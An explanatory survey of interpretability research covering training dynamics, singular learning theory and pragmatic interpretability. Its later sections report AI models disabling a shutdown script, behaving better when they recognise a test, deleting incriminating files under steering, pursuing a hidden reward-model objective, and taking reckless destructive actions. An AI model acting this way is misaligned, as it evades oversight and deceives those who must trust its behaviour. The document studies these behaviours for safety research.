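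Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Features already present in the random starting weights weakened suddenly at about step 128, recovered, and then gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about that point, features' directions also shifted until they were nearly at right angles to their earlier ones. Afterwards they turned slowly, and most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually.

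More complex features tended to form later, but the relationship was loose. A language model rated 100 features for complexity from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature peaked. The pattern was clearer for particular types of feature. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most features for repeated patterns arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

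This seems to conflict with the results of Tigges and colleagues, who usually saw induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. But Tigges and colleagues scored the behaviour of attention heads in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, while Ge and colleagues tracked features in one middle layer of a larger model. Early in training, a model might acquire a basic ability to continue patterns, then go on adding features for particular kinds of pattern much later. Reports of when an ability appears should therefore state how it was measured.

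Crosscoders can also detect changes that test scores miss. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied how three models with about a billion parameters learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. Pythia 1B went from near chance to above 90% accuracy between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed at about the same level. To see which features mattered at each point, they estimated the effect of removing a feature at each checkpoint, $\mathrm{IE}_c$, and calculated that checkpoint's share of the total:

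$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

A feature for words ending in "-ans", such as "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points. More generally, features for grammatical categories replaced detectors for particular pieces of words, and this continued long after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, shared features replaced several that were at first specific to one language, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages.

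In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study checkpoints, layers and model sizes together. They found that features appear at clear thresholds in training time and scale.

Crosscoders share some weaknesses with ordinary sparse autoencoders, whose features depend partly on their random starting point. Bayazit and colleagues got accurate reconstructions with three different seeds, but the three runs may still have learned different features. Because each feature has one strength per token for all checkpoints, a concept that the model gradually applies to different words might misleadingly show up as one feature fading and another replacing it. Labelling the features also takes judgement, and Bayazit and colleagues warn that features from very early checkpoints are especially hard to interpret.

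### Sudden scores and smooth averages

A change can look sudden because of how researchers score it. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. If it gets each digit right or wrong independently, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Someone who scored only complete answers would see almost no success and then a jump. Kendiukhov describes a dispute over whether this explains the apparently sudden abilities of larger models. Some researchers called such abilities a "mirage" produced by the choice of metric, while others still found sharp jumps with continuous metrics. The choice of metric therefore probably does not account for every jump.

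If researchers know the mechanism behind an ability, they can measure the mechanism directly. The classic example is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples and only much later, suddenly, gets new examples right. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

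They worked out the algorithm from the finished network. It represents each number as an angle at a few frequencies, using sines and cosines. For inputs $a$ and $b$, it combines these with trigonometric identities and scores every possible answer $c$ by adding terms of the form

$$\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big),$$

where each $\omega$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. Every term reaches its maximum when $c$ is the correct answer. For wrong answers, the terms at different frequencies tend to cancel.

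This gave Nanda and colleagues two measures of progress. For the first, they removed the important frequencies from the network's output and calculated the loss on the training examples. This would hardly affect a network that had only memorised the examples, so a rising loss meant the network had come to rely on the algorithm. For the second, they kept only those frequencies, so a falling loss meant the algorithm was becoming able to do the task by itself.

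In the main run, the network memorised its training examples within about 1,400 epochs. For about the next 8,000, the ordinary losses on training and new examples stayed nearly flat, but both measures showed the algorithm steadily forming. The loss on new examples fell sharply only afterwards, while weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, was removing the memorised answers. Researchers could calculate these measures only because they had already worked out how the finished network operated, so they cannot use this method to detect an unfamiliar mechanism as it forms.

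The opposite can also happen, with a smooth curve covering many sudden changes. If a model learns hundreds of skills, each abruptly but at different times, its average loss can still fall smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such skills by grouping examples whose losses changed at the same times. One example may need several skills, however, so they also split each change in loss among different directions in the space of weights. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$, the main part of the contribution from one checkpoint to the next is

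$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

The first factor is the slope of the loss on $x$ along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved in that direction. With a slope of −0.2 and a movement of 0.5, this direction would account for a 0.1 drop in the loss. The method, called POLCA, also corrects for the curvature of the loss surface. It uses directions in which the loss curves most sharply at some point in training.

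Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but did not isolate the cases that required carrying a one, which made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, they made up 97% of one group. Of POLCA's groups, 36% changed most sharply after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the ordinary groups did. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups such as the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause.

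These results make it plausible that smooth loss curves hide many smaller breakthroughs, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the figures. POLCA groups the examples again for every direction, so it has many more chances to produce one nearly pure group. Kangaslahti and colleagues also date a breakthrough by the point where a curve bends most sharply. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so a late date does not by itself show a sudden change. The method needs very frequent checkpoints, every 20 steps in the addition experiment, which would be hard to save and process for a large model.

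### Singular learning theory

Methods that measure the loss surface mostly come from singular learning theory. The theory's idealised learner spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights, giving more to settings that fit the data well. A region with many good settings can therefore receive more probability in total than the region that contains the best one.

Free energy measures this trade-off. It is the negative logarithm of a region's total weight in the learner's calculation, so regions with lower free energy are more probable. After $n$ data points, the free energy of a region is roughly

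$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss at the best point in the region and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of the solution there. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. Because $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, a complex solution with a lower loss can overtake a simple one as data accumulates.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a $\lambda$ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.48 and a $\lambda$ of 40. After 1,000 data points, their free energies are about 569 and 756, so the simple solution is much more probable. After 100,000, they are about 50,115 and 48,461, so the complex one is much more probable. The free energies are equal at about 14,400 data points. Near that point the learner switches quickly from the simple solution to the complex one, a change known in the theory as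 a phase transition.

A model with only two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows what $\lambda$ measures. If the loss is $u^2 + v^2$, the settings with a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum form a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ halves the area. If the loss is just $u^2$, then $v$ can take any value, and halving $\varepsilon$ shrinks only the range of $u$, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. In general, halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume of these settings by $2^\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A solution has a low $\lambda$ if the weights can vary in many ways without making the model worse.

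In ordinary statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are called singular because many changes to their weights leave the output the same. Their $\lambda$ can therefore be much smaller, and it can differ from one solution to another. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the value of $\lambda$ around a particular setting of the weights.

### Estimating the LLC

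Nobody can measure the volume directly in a model with millions of weights. Researchers instead sample weights near the current setting $w^*$ and calculate

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, and $\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]$ is its average over the sampled weights. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss, and is often set to $1/\log n$. To get the samples, researchers start at $w^*$ and repeatedly take small steps that lower the loss, add random noise, and pull the weights gently back towards $w^*$.

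With 10,000 examples and that choice of $\beta$, $n\beta$ is about 1,086. If a model's current loss is 2.000 and the sampled weights have an average loss of 2.030, the estimate is about 33. For a second model with the same current loss but a sampled average of 2.010, the estimate is about 11. The second model's loss rises less when its weights are disturbed, so it takes less information to specify them well enough.

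These estimates have several sources of error. They rely on a limited number of samples, which depend on the step size, the noise and the strength of the pull towards $w^*$. The formula also assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, and also that nobody knows the true value for a transformer, so the estimates can't be checked against it. They think the estimates at least rank attention heads correctly by complexity. That would be enough for most of their claims, but it would not justify treating the numbers as exact.

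### Stages in a small transformer

Some of the clearest results come from a transformer with two layers of attention heads, no feed-forward blocks and about 3 million parameters. Researchers divided its training into five stages by finding where the LLC curve levelled off or changed direction, then used other tests to see what the model was learning. It first learned bigrams, then longer common phrases. Next it formed heads that attend to the previous token, then the induction heads that depend on them. In the last stage it changed little. Most of the boundaries between stages were hard to see in the loss. The LLC usually rose as new structure formed, but it fell during the third stage, and the researchers could not explain why.

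An LLC for a whole model doesn't show which part has changed, so Wang and colleagues introduced two refinements. The weight-refined LLC disturbs only one component, such as an attention head, and keeps the other weights fixed. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

They calculated the weight-refined LLC of each head throughout training and used an algorithm to group the curves by shape. The groups matched the types of head they had identified separately by studying the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, induction heads had low values at the end of training, as expected of heads that follow a simple rule. Heads that had memorised many common phrases had high values. This agreement is encouraging, but the model has only 16 heads, and those in a much larger model may not form such clear groups.

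The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code, which suggested that it had specialised. Wang and colleagues checked this by removing each head and seeing which predictions worsened most. Removing the head with the higher LLC on code did more harm to predictions of patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

The refined LLCs also led the researchers to a circuit that nobody had described. They measured the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only the simpler patterns that such a model can learn. For a group of first-layer heads, the LLC began to fall during the third of the five stages. These heads seemed to be losing some simple phrases and starting to pass information to the second layer. Path patching supported this by showing that a second-layer head that closes brackets and quotation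 marks came to depend on information from the first-layer heads when one pair was nested inside another, but depended on it little when there was only one pair. The LLC can therefore help researchers decide where to look for a mechanism, though here they still needed patching to establish what the heads were doing.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

All the models described so far are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and researchers studied them during pretraining or on artificial tasks. The largest has 12 billion parameters, and many of the detailed internal measurements come from far smaller models. Some methods would take a lot of computation to scale up. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train a crosscoder for three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, and they expect difficulties with models above 7 billion parameters.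 Behaviour is easier to measure in large models, and researchers could also use such measurements to study development during reinforcement learning.

For example, researchers might ask whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to please its grader. A model that does what users want will usually please the grader too, so it is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour which of the two it is aiming for. One possible experiment would take checkpoints from different points in a training run, train each to believe that the grader wants one thing and users want another, and observe which it does. If later checkpoints did what the grader wanted more often, that would be evidence that the tendency had grown during training.

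This design would separate two motives that usually lead to the same behaviour. But a single run could not show how much the result depends on the seed or the tasks, and the experiment would not identify what had changed inside the model.

The range of training tasks might also matter. A trick that works in one coding exercise earns reward only there, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards may earn it on almost every task. It is therefore reasonable to hypothesise that more varied training would favour the habit over the trick. To test this, researchers would need to train models with the same computing budget, vary only the range of tasks, and repeat each run with several seeds.

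## What pragmatic interpretability asks, and its results so far

The pragmatic question, which asks what an interpretation lets people do that a simpler method does not, comes down to a comparison. For a given task, let $U$ be a score for how well a method does the task, minus what the method costs. The value of an interpretability method is then

$$\Delta = U(\text{interpretability method}) - \max_{b} U(b),$$

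where $b$ ranges over the baselines, such as prompting, fine-tuning or reading the model's output. Suppose a detector built from a model's internal features catches 90% of the scam messages in a test. That sounds good, but if an ordinary classifier catches 92% at the same cost and with no more false alarms, $\Delta$ is negative and nobody has a practical reason to use the detector. Researchers rarely calculate $\Delta$ like this, because success, cost and reliability are hard to put on one scale. The comparison still matters, because a method can look impressive until someone tries the alternative.

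"Pragmatic" has two other meanings that are easily confused with this one. In linguistics, pragmatics is the study of how context affects what people mean, for example why "Can you pass the salt?" is usually a request. A researcher who looks for the part of a model that handles such requests is asking a mechanistic question about linguistic pragmatics. Some philosophers hold a pragmatic view of explanation, in which how good an explanation is depends on who is asking and what they already know. An explanation can be good in this sense without helping anyone make a better decision.

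### Goals, proxy tasks and simple methods

In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team that had spent years on mechanistic research announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes what the team does instead. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 researchers were working full-time on pragmatic interpretability.

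The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, to turn out well for humanity. That goal is too distant to guide a research project, so each project needs a more specific one, which the team calls a North Star. One example is to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them. The researchers can't experiment on future models, so they choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star. They check a proxy by asking whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to the North Star, and they replace it if not.

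They then start with the simplest methods. These include prompting, steering, probing, reading the model's written reasoning, and starting the model's answer for it with words such as "My secret plan is" to see how it continues. They develop a new method only when the existing ones have failed, and they accept a complicated method if it does better than the existing ones in a comparison.

Some projects start from curiosity, with no proxy task in mind. For these, the team recommends choosing a setting that resembles future systems in important ways and setting a time limit (its own target is two weeks). When the time is up, the researchers look for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they may set one more limited period, but should then move on.

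In one such project, researchers supervised by the team studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token, on text the reasoning model had written. The two models' predictions mostly agreed. The large differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could carry on reasonably well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but had not learned when to. To test this, they had the base model write the text, used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, and triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers thought of the proxy task only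 after they had the idea, which the team allows.

Google DeepMind distinguishes contributions to method from contributions to understanding. Researchers who propose a method have to show that it beats the baselines, while those who offer an explanation have to derive a nontrivial prediction from it and test that prediction, ideally without relying on interpretability's own concepts. For example, the team would be more convinced that a vector represents awareness of being tested if steering with it changed how often a model attempted blackmail than if the vector only activated on relevant text.

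The team pursues this programme because it believes that AGI is the priority and that research should pay off within about ten years. The team says that either belief is enough to motivate some of its approach, and that it would want objective tests even for purely scientific work.

### One proxy task from start to finish

The team's study of shutdown resistance shows the whole process. The researchers wanted to learn how to tell whether a model's apparent misbehaviour reflects a bad motive or has an innocent explanation. This will matter if a company catches a model doing something alarming and has to decide how to respond.

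The proxy task was to explain a behaviour of existing models. A model solves a series of maths problems on a computer, running a command to get each new one. The researchers warn it that asking for another problem will trigger a shutdown before it has finished them all. The shutdown script is on the same computer, and some models disable it so that they can continue. Some do this even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. One might take this as evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

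The researchers studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, and examining its internals would have taken substantial resources. They first read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused. It had been instructed both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, could not do both, and sometimes prioritized the problems. To test this explanation, they added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute precedence. The model then complied every time, and the researchers ended their investigation.

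In this case the baseline was enough to explain the behaviour, so looking inside the model would only have added effort. The evidence for the explanation is good but limited to this model and setting. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Gemini's full compliance also doesn't prove that it has no tendency to preserve itself, since a clear order might override that tendency.

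### Actionability

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a standard for judging interpretability research after it has produced a result. They call research actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards some objective outside interpretability. An action here is a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies the action, from "This could inform safety research" to a full specification with implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. A proposal can be highly concrete but unvalidated, as when researchers describe exactly how to make a model cheaper to train but never try it.

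Orgad and colleagues rate the discovery of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small low on both dimensions. The discovery came with no particular recommendation for action, though later research built on it. They give high ratings on both dimensions to methods for editing facts in a model's weights, because these methods grew out of findings about how feed-forward blocks store information and researchers have tested them.

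They also object to interpretability researchers "grading on a curve", meaning comparing their methods only with one another. They want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, evidence that results hold across models and random seeds, and interventions that leave unrelated abilities intact. An explanation meant for a doctor or another user should be judged by whether that person makes better decisions with it. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that explanations do not reliably improve decisions.

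The two proposals overlap a good deal but have different criteria for success. The shutdown study fits Google DeepMind's programme even though nobody looked inside the model, and a fix with no explanation would also have fit. Orgad and colleagues require an insight about the model, so a better prompt found by trial and error would not qualify.

They also count improvements in performance, while Google DeepMind focuses on safety. In one of their examples, researchers estimated which training demonstrations had helped or harmed a robot's learning, discarded the harmful ones, and matched or beat the best existing results with 33% of the original data. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives other examples, including better language model designs that followed from the discovery of induction heads. Some safety researchers see such gains as a drawback because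 they may speed up the development of dangerous systems.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known result of pragmatic interpretability came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In one set of 100 invented scenarios, the model could do something unethical for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. It never did, but in over 80% of the scenarios it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it might not behave as well in real use.

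Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers first used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare the model's activations early in post-training with those at the end. Several features related to fake or fictional content had become much more active on the test scenarios. The model had also begun to remark more often about being tested, so the researchers focused mainly on evaluation awareness.

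They then tried to suppress it. They took ten SAE features that seemed relevant and made four more vectors from pairs of short prompts. In one pair, a prompt described an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation and the other described an AI talking with a user. If $a(p)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $p$, the steering vector and the steered activation are

$$v = a(p_{\text{test}}) - a(p_{\text{real}}), \qquad h' = h - \alpha v,$$

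where $h$ is the normal activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They applied the change at every token.

In the 100 scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. For most vectors, the rate was either zero or between 1% and 5%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions, so the effect was not just due to disturbing the model.

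In one scenario, the model played an AI assistant at a company and had been sharing the company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan was due, and during a maintenance period the model could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Normally it refused to delete them, without mentioning a test. With one of the testing vectors suppressed, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model can recognise a test, and behave differently because of it, without saying so.

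The results varied considerably between sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Older Claude Sonnet 4, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented opportunities for misconduct | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

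Even with its evaluation awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 and often much better. Anthropic concludes that awareness explains part of the improvement over earlier models but not all of it. Google DeepMind's summary, that these tests had been measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment, therefore goes further than the evidence.

The 8–9% figure represents eight or nine scenarios and comes from the most effective of 14 vectors. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent. Steering may have made the model reason less well, and a vector might combine awareness of testing with something about ethics. Anthropic thinks the second explanation is less likely because the prompt pairs contain nothing about good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. The result is therefore stronger evidence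 that the original score of zero was misleading than that the model would misbehave 8–9% of the time in real use.

The researchers also tested whether the features' activations predicted misaligned behaviour when nobody altered them, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model that misbehaved slightly more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activations predicted misaligned behaviour only a little better than chance. The features therefore explain a small part of the natural variation, and Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism. One possibility is that recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more prominent.

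Google DeepMind concludes that a simple method beat a sophisticated one. Nanda (2025) says more bluntly in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the field's efforts at near-complete understanding were useless here, and that subtracting one pair of prompts worked. This is mostly fair, since years of research on SAEs had not produced a clearly better way to steer. But in a separate set of longer, multi-turn tests by Anthropic, one SAE feature and one prompt-pair vector each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. SAEs had also helped to identify the problem.

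It is harder to say whether steering beat the baselines, because Anthropic's experiments compared vectors with each other and with random features, not with more realistic tests. Such tests are the obvious alternative to steering, and Anthropic expects awareness to matter less in them. Google DeepMind argues that they are very hard to make, partly because models can recognise text written by another language model. That difficulty is a good reason to expect steering to help.

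### What later system cards report

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 and then, in early 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the system card's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested led to "modest increases" in certain kinds of misbehaviour. According to the card, Opus 4.6 can also often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Anthropic also used attribution graphs and SAE features to investigate the model's behaviour.

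METR, an outside organisation that assesses the risks of advanced models, examined Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it recommends a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

Evaluation awareness was still a problem in June 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It also found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, and of reasoning about how graders would score it, though the model did not always verbalise either. Steering lets evaluators check how far a test result depends on the model recognising the test, but it has not produced models that behave the same whether or not they are being tested.

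Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *Section 4b* summarises a similar analysis of reckless actions by Claude Mythos Preview. Steering the model towards states labelled "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, the positive-emotion vectors also tended to be more active just before a destructive action. Few people would have thought to look for this, so it shows how internal methods can suggest new hypotheses. The finding would be highly actionable if developers used it to prevent such actions and this worked better than, say, a prompt telling the model to stop and think.

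Steering has also come close to everyday use. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter queries and steer the deployed model, without telling the user, to avoid helping people develop rival frontier models. After strong criticism, it changed the policy within 48 hours and now visibly passes such queries to an older model. Critics objected to the secrecy, a problem that testing the method's technical performance would not have revealed.

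### A blind search for a hidden objective

One proxy task tests understanding directly. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. It was to do whatever the model believed reward models (the automatic graders used in training) would score highly, even if users would not want it. Three teams found the objective, using a mixture of SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data.

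The researchers knew the right answer because they had created the objective, which they would not have done for a naturally trained model. The audit also allowed different methods to be compared on the same problem. Google DeepMind values it as a test of whether researchers can find out what is going on inside a model.

It is less convincing as evidence for internal methods in particular, because the teams had access to a dataset that included a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents from the special training. Google DeepMind points out that some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for suspicious text. A model that acquired a bad objective by accident would probably not come with documents that describe it.

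*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes another use of deliberately altered models. Hua and colleagues trained several models to behave differently when they were being evaluated. Because researchers know how such a model behaves outside tests, they can check whether steering restores that behaviour, which nobody could do for Sonnet 4.5.

### Practical tests of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team could not say how much accuracy was enough or what it would be useful for. The researchers say they learned far more once they tested SAEs on practical tasks.

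One task was to detect a property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful. An ordinary linear probe gives an activation vector $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$. An SAE probe first converts $x$ into feature strengths $z$ and then uses only a few of them:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i \in S} w_i z_i + b,$$

where $S$ is a small set of features. The team expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar kinds of text. An ordinary probe can draw on any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones. If most harmful requests in the training data happen to be short, for instance, it may partly learn to detect short requests. A researcher can read the labels of a few SAE features and should be able to leave out a feature for length.

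The prediction was largely wrong, and SAEs did similarly badly at removing unwanted knowledge from models. In at least one partial exception, Nguyen and colleagues found that SAEs detected personal information better than ordinary methods, although ordinary methods did better when all the text was in English.

SAEs did better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. In a project on why models invent facts, researchers noticed features that were active on the names of people and things the model had information about, and others that were active on unfamiliar names. By steering with these features, they could make the model invent an answer where it would normally say it didn't know, or claim ignorance about something it knew. Nanda thinks SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but work less well than steering vectors and linear probes when the concept is already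 known. This makes sense because researchers train SAEs without specifying which concepts will matter.

Wu and colleagues found much the same with AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that compares methods on two Gemma 2 models. Prompting was best at steering, which means making the model's output express a given concept, and fine-tuning came second. Simple methods that use activations were best at detecting concepts. SAEs were not competitive on either task. Orgad and colleagues cite the steering results as a reason for researchers to compare their methods with alternatives from outside interpretability.

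AxBench and the Sonnet 4.5 case involve different problems, which is why they seem to support opposite conclusions about steering. A developer who wants a model to mention a topic can just ask it to, because models are heavily trained to follow instructions. Asking a model to believe that it isn't being tested is much less likely to work, because insisting that a scenario is real may make the scenario look more suspicious. Steering is therefore most likely to be useful where instructions are unreliable.

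### Probes in production

Internal methods have their clearest practical advantage in detection, largely because they need less compute. A model computes its activations anyway, so applying a linear probe to them adds very little work. The usual alternative is to run a second language model on every conversation.

Google uses probes in deployed versions of Gemini to help detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying research, which focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was that existing kinds of probe did not transfer well from short inputs to long ones. A harmful passage may be a small part of a very long input, so a probe that averages over the whole text can miss it. The researchers designed probes that coped better with length, but found that they also needed varied training data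 to handle other changes, such as conversations with many turns. Combining probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best balance of accuracy and computing cost.

An invented example shows why the combination works. Suppose that 100 of every million conversations are harmful, and that a probe catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags about 10,100 conversations, fewer than one in a hundred of them harmful, so blocking them all would be unacceptable. But if a language model then checks only the flagged conversations, it reads about 1% of the total. If the model also catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless conversations remain flagged.

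A probe like this is high in both concreteness and validation, in Orgad and colleagues' terms, but it provides almost no understanding of how Gemini works. It still fits Google DeepMind's programme, which includes any useful work with a model's internals, whether or not that work produces understanding. Because production probes provide so little understanding, they are weak evidence that understanding a model's mechanism makes the model safer.

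### How a proxy can mislead

A proxy task can become a bad guide once people try hard to succeed at it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly endorses the programme but describes this risk as present throughout it.

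The Sonnet 4.5 experiments show how easily this could happen. A search for the steering vector that makes the model misbehave most would also favour vectors that cause misbehaviour by themselves, so the vector it found would not necessarily reveal the most about the model's true character. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team behind the steering experiments, told Google DeepMind that one should optimise only for suppressing awareness of being tested, and measure misbehaviour without optimising for it. Researchers would still have to choose among vectors, because many stop the model from mentioning tests without changing what it does. Anthropic tuned the steering strength for the largest observable effect, which is a mild version of the same problem, though the random-feature control limits how much this could have distorted the result.

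Google DeepMind's main safeguard is to keep the larger goal in mind and replace the proxy when success on it no longer means progress towards that goal. The team advises researchers to look regularly for ways to succeed at the proxy task without making such progress, and to test on different kinds of data. Where no good proxy exists, the team would usually rather wait. For example, it says it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until there are better natural examples of models lying. These precautions help with faults that researchers can find today, but they can't establish that a proxy will still be a good one for much more capable models. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

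Repeating an experiment on each new model gives some evidence about whether findings from one model hold for later ones. Suppressing evaluation awareness still had an effect in Opus 4.6, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was a reasonable proxy for at least the next few models. The effect was modest, though. Opus 4.6 may behave well for reasons that have little to do with being tested, or the vectors used for suppression may no longer capture all of its awareness. We can't tell which from the rate of misbehaviour alone.

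*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a more basic objection to proxy tasks. It argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and success at a metric together, because the metric ends up displacing understanding. Its example is a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. An evaluator who relied on it could score well on a benchmark and still have a false picture of the model.

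Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers can predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving people, or design an input that should confuse the model if their explanation is right. The hidden-objective audit is another such test. This is a good answer for those tasks, since someone with a false explanation should usually fail them. It works less well for tasks that only require changing or detecting a behaviour, because a steering vector or probe can succeed without anyone knowing why. Lindsey's team also worked in a different order from the one Google DeepMind recommends for focused projects. The team first wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use, and worked out afterwards how the result could be useful. Google DeepMind accepts that this worked, and attributes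 the success partly to the team's good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers do not have.

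## Whether useful interpretation requires complete understanding

Google DeepMind's team used to pursue ambitious interpretability, the programme of understanding a network's computation completely. It now wants more researchers to choose proxy tasks instead. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Near-complete reverse-engineering of a leading model is still far off.
2. Partial understanding has already produced useful results.
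3. Researchers without objective feedback easily deceive themselves about their progress.
4. Time is limited, because dangerous systems may arrive within a few years.
5. Therefore, more interpretability researchers should work from proxy tasks.

The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment. Its advice is about what the next researcher should work on. If 80 of 100 researchers were pursuing complete understanding and 20 were working on proxy tasks, someone could think highly of the 80 and still advise the next researcher to join the 20. The advice therefore depends on how researchers are currently distributed, and the team says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

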